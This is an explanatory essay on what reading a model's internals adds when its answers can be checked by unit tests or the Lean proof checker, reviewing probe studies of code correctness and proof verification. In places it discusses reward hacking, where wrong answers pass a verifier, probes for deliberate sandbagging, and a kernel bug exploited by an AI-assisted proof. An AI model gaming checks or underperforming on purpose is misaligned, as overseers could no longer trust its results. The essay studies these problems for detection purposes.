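# What Understanding a Model's Internals Adds When Its Answers Are Cheap to Check

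## What a cheap check settles and what it leaves open

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a neural network's internal computations to explain how it arrives at its outputs. People usually want this explanation because they can't tell whether the outputs are right. For some tasks, though, they can easily find out. For example, a computer can quickly confirm that a proposed timetable has no clashes, even if the timetable took a long time to find. A procedure that accepts or rejects an answer with far less work than finding it takes is called a check, or verifier. When a task has a verifier, we can ask what looking inside the model still adds.

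### Finding and checking

The textbook case is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula combines variables, each true or false, into clauses, and the task is to choose values that make every clause true. Take this formula, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ d)

Four variables allow sixteen assignments. Each clause rules out the two in which all three of its parts are false, and the seven clauses here rule out fourteen different ones. In the two that remain, a is false, b and d are true, and c can be either. Finding one of these by trial and error can take fifteen tries, while checking an assignment takes a single pass over the seven clauses. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ assignments to try, but checking one still takes a single pass over the clauses. Real solvers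 use much better methods than trial and error, but no known algorithm is fast on every formula.

Whether such an algorithm can exist is the P versus NP question. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, but that nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP≠VNP, a close algebraic analogue of P≠NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the field has treated the VP versus VNP problem as a warm-up since the late 1970s.

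In graph coloring, too, checking an answer can take less work than finding one. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a coloring must give the two ends of every edge different colors. For a ring of five points, red, green, red, green, blue works. Confirming this takes five comparisons, one per edge, while there are 243 ways to assign three colors to the points.

Proofs need a formal language before a computer can check them. Lean is the one most popular among mathematicians, and a small Lean proof that the square of an odd number is odd looks like this:

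```
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2*k + 1) :
    ∃ m, n*n = 2*m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2*k*k + 2*k, by ring⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement. The rest takes the k for which n = 2k + 1, gives 2k² + 2k as the m for which n² = 2m + 1, and leaves the algebra to an automatic routine. Lean would have rejected the proof if it had given 2k² + k instead. A laptop can run this check in seconds, but larger proofs need more computing resources. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, describes how an ordinary machine ran out of memory on it. Compiling the proof took a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

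The fourth example is a program with unit tests, which run a function on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024)
assert is_leap(2000)
assert not is_leap(2023)
```

All three tests pass in microseconds, but the function is wrong because it treats 1900 as a leap year. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

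This last check is partial, meaning that it covers only some cases. The other three are exact, meaning that they accept an answer only if it meets the formal statement in every case. (An exact check is itself software and can have faults. The September 2026 release notes of Lean (2026) list three in its core that AI testing exposed and its developers repaired.) The same software can be checked both ways. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI model rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the library's test suite, which covered only the files somebody chose. The model then proved that, for every file under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed file returns the original.

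### When the answer is that there is none

The satisfying assignment in the SAT example is a certificate, which is extra data that makes an answer quick to check. Every satisfiable formula has a short certificate, because an assignment contains only one value per variable.

Adding an eighth clause, (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d), rules out the last two satisfying assignments, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable. No single assignment can show this. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) uses this formula as an example and prints a four-line refutation. Each line adds or deletes a clause, and a program can confirm that no addition makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The last line adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

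Nobody knows whether any proof system has a short refutation for every unsatisfiable formula, which is the question of NP versus coNP. Some systems certainly do not. For example, n + 1 pigeons obviously do not fit into n holes, one to a hole, yet Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) lists this principle as exponentially hard for weak systems.

Heule and colleagues' main result shows that a yes can be much easier to check than a no. They asked whether one can color the numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4, 5, has a single color. This is possible up to n = 7,824, and a computer can check a valid coloring in a second. It becomes impossible at 7,825, and the proof of that fills almost 200 terabytes and took about 35,000 processor hours to find and 16,000 to check. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes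 another team's repeat of the work, using a checker whose own code had been formally proved correct. Solving took 508 processor days and checking took 2,608, so checking the answer required about five times as much computation as finding it.

The same is true of coloring problems. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey proved that four colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points at distance one have different colors. His proof uses a graph of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later reduced to 509 (Gasarch, 2026, *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*). Anyone can check a proposed four-coloring of the smaller graph edge by edge, but showing that none of the 4⁵⁰⁹ possible colorings works takes a proof.

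### The case against looking inside

A sceptic can argue that interpretability is unnecessary when every answer is checked before use, because it then does not matter how the model found the answer. The undated essay *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* notes that a reader can trust a proof without trusting the mathematician, but someone who cannot judge a chess move has to trust the player. It names three ways to gain confidence in an AI's answer: verify the answer, verify the network, or trust the training that produced the network. An exact check makes the first possible, so the sceptic sees no need for the other two.

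A satisfying assignment satisfies the formula whether its source was competent, lucky or malicious, and it still does if the user switches to another model whose weights are secret. Evidence from a network's internals is statistical, and no such evidence could justify rejecting an assignment that makes every clause true. The user can also discard failed attempts and try again with little effort. If a model succeeds on one attempt in five, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts yields an answer that passes the check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

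In practice, the sceptic seems to be right. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's system wrote those 13 million lines in eleven days. Lean could check them without any account of how the model wrote them. In one small experiment, reported in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, comparing two strings of text caught every cheat that an internal detector was meant to catch.

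The argument is right for a single answer to a correctly stated problem when the check is exact. Many uses of AI models don't meet all three conditions.

### What a passed check leaves open

A check tests an answer that already exists, so it doesn't predict whether the next attempt will succeed. The 89% above assumed a success rate of one in five. On a harder problem the rate might be one in ten thousand, or the formula might have no solution, in which case the search can never end. Ten rejections look the same in all three cases. This matters little when an attempt takes a second, but a lot when it takes a team of AI agents a day.

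Acceptance also doesn't show that the check tested what the user wanted. The difference between what was tested and what was wanted is the specification gap, and even exact checks have it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger "specification risk" and leave it with the human, since Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the intended one. Xena's post gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean compiles. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers and n ≥ 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it could pass. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would instead let a worthless proof through.

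Reading the statement is the obvious remedy, and it works for short statements. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked the hardest of them carefully. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and according to the same post, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. In an earlier talk, de Moura advertised the zlib result as holding "for every possible input", but the theorem applies only up to one gigabyte and does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it.

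Training can widen the gap between passing a check and being right. Developers often reward a model whenever its answer passes a check, but some wrong answers pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracked a small neural policy trained with such a check. When the hacked share started at one half, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded period. When it started at one tenth, both rose. A model can therefore get worse while its pass rate rises. Even a correct answer can fall short if the user wanted a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a check of the final answer cannot distinguish a derived result from a guess that the model tested.

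Tests can also miss failures on rare inputs. The leap-year function fails on three years in every 400. A hundred test years drawn at random from that cycle would miss all three almost half the time, and tests confined to the years 1901–2099 would always miss them. A model that runs millions of times a day can fail at a rate too low for its tests to detect, and those failures will go unnoticed unless something checks each output.

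Finally, people who see a model prove theorems reliably may go on to ask it for medical advice or a business plan, where answers are hard to check. Its record on proofs is some evidence about its ability, but it does not establish how reliable the model is on these other tasks.

### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A network computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, at each layer between its input and output. A language model computes a new set for every word or word fragment it processes, and anyone with the model's weights can record them.

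The most common way to read hidden states is with a probe, a small classifier trained on them to predict a chosen property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the trained model on many inputs, stores the hidden state h from one layer, and labels each case with the property of interest, such as whether the model's program was correct. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from h. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, w·h + b, and a higher sum means a more confident "yes". Finally, the researcher tests the probe on cases left out of its training.

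A common measure of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores five candidate programs:

| Program | Problem | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | X | yes | 0.6 |
| 3 | Y | no | 0.5 |
| 4 | Y | yes | 0.4 |
| 5 | Y | no | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the three correct programs with each of the two incorrect ones gives six pairs. The correct program has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the pair of programs 3 and 4. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

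The 0.83 overstates how well the probe chooses between programs for the same problem. Four of the six pairs compare a program for problem X with a program for problem Y, and the probe may have picked up only that X is easy. Within-problem AUROC uses only pairs that answer the same problem, which here are programs 4 and 3 and programs 4 and 5. The probe ranks one of these two pairs correctly, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

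### Information present and information used

A high score that survives that test shows that the hidden state contains information about the property. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe and the model are trained separately and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's prediction to the model's output. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy that demonstrates this. They built training data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the model's task, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. A hidden state can also carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never access. The probe may also score well by memorizing. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels that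 could be learned only by memorizing, and the more flexible probes often did well on them.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method from Elazar and colleagues that removes the direction a linear probe has found. In the simplest version, the state h becomes h − (w·h / w·w)w, where w is the probe's direction. This removes the component of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model's behavior then changes, and removing a random direction does not have the same effect, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. If behavior stays the same, the model was not relying on that direction, though it may hold the same information elsewhere.

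A mechanistic interpretation must do much more. It must describe the algorithm that the network runs and tie that algorithm to the network's components. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) treats an interpretation as a readable program with one step for each component, plus two translators, one from hidden states to the program's symbols and one back. The paper sets four conditions, each of which must hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. The first two require every step of the program to give the same result as the matching component, after translation, both when the step is tested by itself and when the program runs from the beginning. The other two require the network's final output to stay the same when a program step replaces the matching component, and when the program replaces all the components up to a given point. Testing steps one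 at a time is not enough because errors can add up. Ten steps that each fail on 2% of inputs could together fail on as many as 20%. Counting violations on a set of test inputs gives an estimate of ε.

In this scheme, a probe resembles only the first translator. It reads a symbol off the hidden state without showing what computed the symbol or what the model does with it. Probe results on their own are therefore weak evidence that anyone understands the mechanism. They may still be useful, since a forecast of failure can save money even if nobody knows why the forecast works.

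### The yardstick

The usefulness of a model's internals depends on how much they add to the output-only baseline, the best method that uses prompts, outputs and checks but no hidden states. There is some reason to expect that methods using hidden states can do better. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's hidden states while the model gave a false one. But *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that in a deterministic model the complete input determines the activations that follow, so a hidden state holds no information that was absent from the input. It can still offer the same information in a form that is easier to read.

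Some probes do not even offer that, because they pick up what is already plain in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for behaviors such as sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. When the words that gave the behavior away were removed, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the probe scored 0.51, against 0.89 in the unfiltered test. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* uses a fairer design, comparing a probe on a code-reviewing model with asking the same model whether the code is safe.

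Comparisons between probes and output-only methods should also account for cost. Probes are cheap to run, but output-only methods can be too, even though some are expensive, such as having a large model read every transcript. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small separate network trained on records of what AI agents did, without access to the agents' hidden states. The network detected cheating with an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.951 for a language model acting as judge, at roughly one ten-thousandth of the judge's cost per record. A probe should therefore be judged by how much it improves on an output-only baseline at equal cost. The probe's cost includes labels and access to the weights, and the baseline should include the extra attempts and checks that the same money would buy.

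## Predicting that code will fail before it is written or tested

A test suite can judge a program only after a model has written it, and by then the user has paid for the writing. An earlier forecast could save that money. Suppose an attempt at a task passes its tests with probability p, a passing program is worth V, and generating and testing the program cost G and T. On average, the attempt pays when

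pV > G + T

If a passing program is worth a dollar and an attempt costs ten cents, the user should try every task with a better than one in ten chance of success. A user who knows only the model's average pass rate has to treat all tasks alike. A predictor that estimates the chance of success for each task lets the user skip those below one in ten.

The saving depends on when the user gets the estimate. Skipping a task before generation saves both G and T. Once the program exists, the user has already spent G and can save only T. Tests for a short function often run in a fraction of a second, while the model may need to produce thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) to write it. When tests run that quickly, nearly all of the saving comes from skipping generation.

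### Building the predictor

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested such an early forecast on Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. The tasks were 444 programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect tasks and label them. The model wrote one program per task, and Di Cicco ran the unit tests. The programs for 178 tasks passed, or 40.1%. Using one attempt per task ensures that no task appears in both the training and the test data.
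2. Choose where to read the hidden state. Di Cicco used the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole problem but has not yet written anything. Each of the top eight of the model's 36 layers supplied a vector of 2,560 numbers.
3. Fit a linear probe. Di Cicco put the numbers on a common scale, compressed them into the combinations that carry 95% of their variance, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. With only 355 training tasks, a probe with thousands of free weights could fit pure noise, so the regression also penalizes large weights.
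4. Choose the settings without touching the test data. Nobody knows in advance which layer and which penalty work best, and picking the pair with the highest test score would inflate the result. Di Cicco set aside a fifth of the tasks and split the rest into five parts. Each combination of layer and penalty trained on four parts and predicted the fifth, in rotation. The winner then trained on all five parts and faced the tasks set aside once. Di Cicco repeated all this for 50 random splits.
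5. Control for confounds, meaning other properties of the task that also predict the outcome.

The average AUROC over the 50 splits was 0.881. The choice of layer hardly mattered, since all eight performed about equally well.

### Prompt length and difficulty

In this data, prompt length in tokens predicts the outcome by itself, with an AUROC of 0.657. To measure how much of the probe's score came from length, Di Cicco used residualization, which removes the part of the hidden state that length can explain.

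It works on one number of the hidden state at a time. For the j-th number, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to the training tasks, hⱼ ≈ aⱼ + bⱼn, where n is the length of the prompt. If the line for one number is 0.5 + 0.002n, it predicts 1.3 for a prompt of 400 tokens. If the actual value is 1.6, the probe receives the difference, 0.3, which measures how unusual the value is for a prompt of that length. Di Cicco did this for all 2,560 numbers, subtracted the same lines' predictions from the hidden states of the test tasks, and trained a new probe on the differences. The lines have to be fitted to the training tasks alone so that no information about the test tasks leaks into the probe.

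The new probe reached 0.842, so most of the signal survived. A straight line removes only the linear effect of length, so some nonlinear effect might remain. That effect could not explain much of the result, though, because three nonlinear models given only the prompt length reached at most 0.657.

Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation, and the study has no baseline for it. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard. If, for illustration, the three groups were equally large and the model passed 80%, 30% and 10% of them (40% overall), ranking tasks by label alone, with ties counted as half, would give an AUROC of 0.82. On such data, the probe would be only a modest improvement on a three-level label. A probe that only estimated difficulty could still be useful, since new tasks in real use have no difficulty rating. But a classifier trained on the prompt text might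 estimate difficulty too, and the study does not include one.

Di Cicco also stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens. If this cut off some programs that would have passed, the probe may partly have learned which problems need long answers. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt also cannot rank different attempts at the same problem, because that state is the same for all of them.

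### What the forecast is worth

Converting an AUROC into money requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of passing and failing tasks each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUROC of 0.881 then corresponds to d = 1.67.

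At a pass rate of 40.1%, the model would solve 401 of 1,000 tasks. To keep 90% of these, the user sets the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations below their mean, which is 0.39 above the mean of the failing tasks. About 35% of the failing tasks still score above it. The user therefore attempts 361 solvable tasks and 209 unsolvable ones, or 570 in all. That saves 430 attempts and loses 40 solutions. The same calculation for the other predictors gives:

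| Predictor | AUROC | Attempts needed for 361 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.5 | 900 |
| Prompt length | 0.657 | 817 |
| Probe with length removed | 0.842 | 628 |
| Probe | 0.881 | 570 |

An output-only predictor with an AUROC of 0.82 would need about 657 attempts. If one existed, using the hidden states would avoid 87 attempts per 1,000 rather than 430.

The right cut-off depends on how much a solution is worth compared with an attempt. Under the same assumptions, a task at the cut-off that keeps 90% of the solvable tasks has a 24% chance of passing, so that cut-off is right when a solution is worth about four attempts. If a solution is worth twenty attempts, the user should try every task with a chance above 5%, which means trying about 850 of the 1,000 tasks and skipping only about 150. The saving also shrinks as models improve. At a pass rate of 95%, a cut-off that keeps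 90% of the solvable tasks would skip 128 tasks, 95 of which the model would have solved.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. Before relying on a cut-off, the user should check that tasks with a 24% forecast pass about a quarter of the time.

A failed test is a good predictor that further attempts will fail too. Di Cicco gave the model up to four more attempts at each of the 266 tasks it had failed, showing it the error message each time. The model solved 14 on the first repair and six more after that. These 20 solutions took 1,011 attempts, about 50 each, compared with 2.5 per solution in the first round. A user could avoid all of those repairs by giving up after one failure, without using the hidden states.

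### Reading the hidden states after generation

Earlier studies mostly examined a model's hidden states after it had written the program. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) introduced OPENIA, a small classifier that predicts whether code is correct from the last layer's hidden state at the last generated token. They suggest that with hidden states from earlier tokens, the classifier could predict correctness before the program is finished.

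The most informative layer and token differ from model to model, so *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProbe, which learns a weight for each hidden state it uses. AutoProbe takes these states from regularly spaced layers, at the first and last tokens of the whole answer and the first and last tokens of the code within it. It then combines the weighted states into one vector and passes that to a classifier.

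Vu and colleagues tested AutoProbe on six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the program text using two pretrained code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and asked OpenAI's o4-mini whether each program was correct. For standalone problems, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another. They also used tasks from real software projects, where a function depends on code in other files. Most programs for those tasks were wrong, so accuracy can be misleading, and the table also includes the weighted F1 score. This score combines missed cases and false alarms for correct and incorrect programs, and weights the two groups by size. Figures are averages over the six models, and the last row is calculated from the number of correct and incorrect programs in the data.

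| Method | Standalone accuracy | Project accuracy | Project F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoProbe (hidden states) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| OPENIA (hidden states) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| CodeT5+ (text) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CodeBERT (text) | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| o4-mini (text) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "incorrect" | – | 0.82 | 0.73 |

On standalone problems, asking a stronger model to judge the code works far better than reading the hidden states of the model that wrote it. On project code, AutoProbe is no more accurate than always answering "incorrect". Its F1 score is about 0.05 higher, but o4-mini's score is within 0.01 of AutoProbe's, even though o4-mini could not see the rest of the project, as Vu and colleagues point out.

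AutoProbe did best on security, where its accuracy averaged 0.87, compared with about 0.80 for the text classifiers and 0.61 for o4-mini. The labels for that test came from Bandit and CodeQL, two programs that scan code for vulnerabilities without running it. Anyone who has the code can run these scanners, so here the probe was predicting the result of another easy check.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested four models on a different task, picking the one correct program out of four. For each of many tasks, they subtracted the model's hidden state for an incorrect program from its hidden state for a correct one, then took the direction along which these differences varied most. A program's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use software libraries,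 the correct program scored highest 50–56% of the time. Choosing by the models' stated confidence was right 25–41% of the time. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability was right only 5–6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

For that last result, the correct program was always the benchmark's own reference solution, while language models had written the three wrong ones, so a method could succeed by spotting the program that came from a different source. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because the model wrote all the candidates. Picking the highest-scoring candidate solved 51% more BigCodeBench tasks than a single direct attempt, but picking one at random already solved 32.5% more.

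In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried 576 combinations of model, data and method. The best setting for BigCodeBench found the correct program 71–77% of the time, but it was not the best for the other benchmark, and accuracy fell sharply when the direction came from different data. They also built pairs of programs that differed only in a bug, by changing a small detail of a reference solution, such as an operator or a constant, and keeping the versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind well, but this did not carry over to choosing among the original four candidates. One would expect this if the original scores depended partly on differences other than the bug.

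### Forecasts during an agent's run

Predicting failure should save more with coding agents, which search a codebase, edit files and run tests over many steps. The user can stop an agent at any point. The rule then compares pV with the cost of the remaining steps, because the user cannot recover the cost of the earlier ones.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 22,714 runs by two models with public weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on two benchmarks of real software problems. The researchers tested the code after every edit. They trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether the current version parsed, whether it passed all its tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether it had broken anything that used to work. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. For predicting whether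 the code passed all its tests, the probes' AUROC reached 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna.

Other probes predicted the state of the program many steps later. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether the current program passes all tests was about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other. It fell to 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps ahead, and to 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agent's hidden states can be used to predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent makes them.

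The probes may beat chance 25 steps ahead without anticipating code the agent has yet to write. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program 25 steps ahead is often the current one. A probe that detected task difficulty would also beat chance at any distance. Even for the current program, a probe could use whether the agent has edited the code to help predict whether it has fixed or broken anything, since neither is possible before the first edit. The study's only control, training probes on shuffled labels, doesn't rule out these explanations. A fairer baseline would use the task description, the number of edits so far and the latest test output, all available in the agent's log.

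The probe is also no more accurate when predicting 25 steps ahead than prompt length was in Di Cicco's study. A user who relied on such a weak signal to stop runs would stop many that were going to succeed.

### Does the model use the signal?

None of these results shows that the model uses the information the probes find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tested this by changing the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number, called a feature, stands for one recognizable concept. Each feature has a direction in the hidden state that researchers can strengthen or remove.

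Tahimic and Cheng looked for features at the last prompt token that differed between problems the model would solve and problems it would fail. Their best predictors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6, but they call the error predictor reliable because its F1 score for detecting failures was 0.821. The model failed about 70% of the problems, so always predicting failure would also score 0.82. The error predictor comes close to doing this, since its precision and recall imply that it flags about 98% of all problems.

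For the interventions, Tahimic and Cheng chose different features, which were active mostly for one of the two groups. Adding the direction linked to correct code fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the working ones, or about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems. They suggest intervening only when the predictor expects an error, but a predictor that flags nearly everything would prevent few of the new failures.

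Removing the same direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The model clearly depends on this direction, but after the removal it often wrote only comments or nothing at all, which suggests that it needs the direction to produce any code. The result therefore doesn't show that the model tracks whether its code is correct.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace the computation behind each line of code by building an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each internal feature contributed to later features and to the output. A classifier then predicted whether the line was correct from properties of the graph, such as its density and how much of the computation the features did not explain. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, but only 0.53–0.62 when it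 was trained on a different language.

The comparison methods, which relied mainly on the model's output probabilities, scored below 0.60. He and colleagues did not compare the graphs with a linear probe or a text classifier, so the study does not show whether these computationally intensive graphs add anything to simpler methods. The labels also came from GPT-4o's assessment of each line rather than from tests, so a user with access to GPT-4o could have requested that assessment directly.

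The causal evidence from He and colleagues is mainly one worked example. The model was writing a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, but wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`. This mistake can make the program run forever. When they switched off one feature in the middle layers, the model wrote the correct line and finished a working program. The feature therefore influenced that line, but they do not report how often the same kind of edit repairs other programs or breaks working ones.

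## Guiding proof search when a proof checker has the last word

Lean can check a proof one step at a time, whereas a test suite needs a finished program. A prover, a system that searches for formal proofs, therefore gets feedback long before it completes a proof. This feedback shows which steps are correct, but not which correct steps lead to a complete proof.

### Goals, tactics and the kernel

A Lean proof starts from a goal, the statement to prove. Tactics are commands that replace a goal with simpler subgoals, and the proof is complete when none remain. This one shows that if p and q are both true, then so are q and p:

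```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The goal is q ∧ p. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits it into two subgoals, q and p. The assumption h contains proofs of both, so the last two lines each close one subgoal.

As Kim and Yun (2026) describe in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Lean first elaborates each tactic by looking up the lemmas, working out the new subgoals and recording any errors. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks the finished proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Tactics need not be reliable, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof they produce.

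In a neural prover, a language model writes the tactics. Some provers write a whole proof and submit it. Others work step by step. The model reads the current goals and proposes, say, 32 tactics, Lean runs them and discards those that fail, and a search procedure picks which resulting state to work on next. If all 32 tactics worked every time, there would be over 33 million sequences of five steps, so choosing states well can save a lot of computation.

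### What the kernel certifies

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, given the definitions and axioms it uses, but not that the statement is the intended one. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. This attempt to state it has one wrong symbol:

```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
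  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The arrow means "if … then", so the theorem requires only a number p that is a twin prime if it is greater than n. The proof uses p = 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition p > n never holds and there is nothing left to prove. Lean accepts this, and the same proof would work whatever came after the arrow. With ∧ in place of the arrow, the statement is the real conjecture and the proof fails.

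Xena's post of November 2026 gives four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them as whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. The site applied them to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 of the pages' statements went beyond what the files proved.

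Some of the AI-written mathematics of 2026 has the same gap between paper and code. One paper in OpenAI's October release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but according to Xena, the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture itself. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. According to the papers, infinitely many spaces violate it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof for one of them. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim that there are infinitely many still depends on the proofs in the papers.

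Long statements are harder to compare with their intended meaning. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, Lean's human-checked mathematics library. For the classification of finite simple groups, according to Xena, the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove, like the misplaced arrow. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that rushing to formalize mathematics could do lasting damage.

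Reading the prover's hidden states would not repair a wrong statement supplied to it by someone else. The available remedies check and correct the text of the statement. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 298 Lean statements by having a language model draft each one and correct it until it compiled. A second model and a human expert then compared the statement with the original problem, and another expert reviewed the result.

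The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a fault in the kernel, and that it also passed an outdated version of an independent checker because of an unrelated fault there. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, including con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of its consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who created con-leche, has not seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean without being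 asked to. Rechecking a proof with several kernels requires no access to the model that wrote it.

### Choosing the next step

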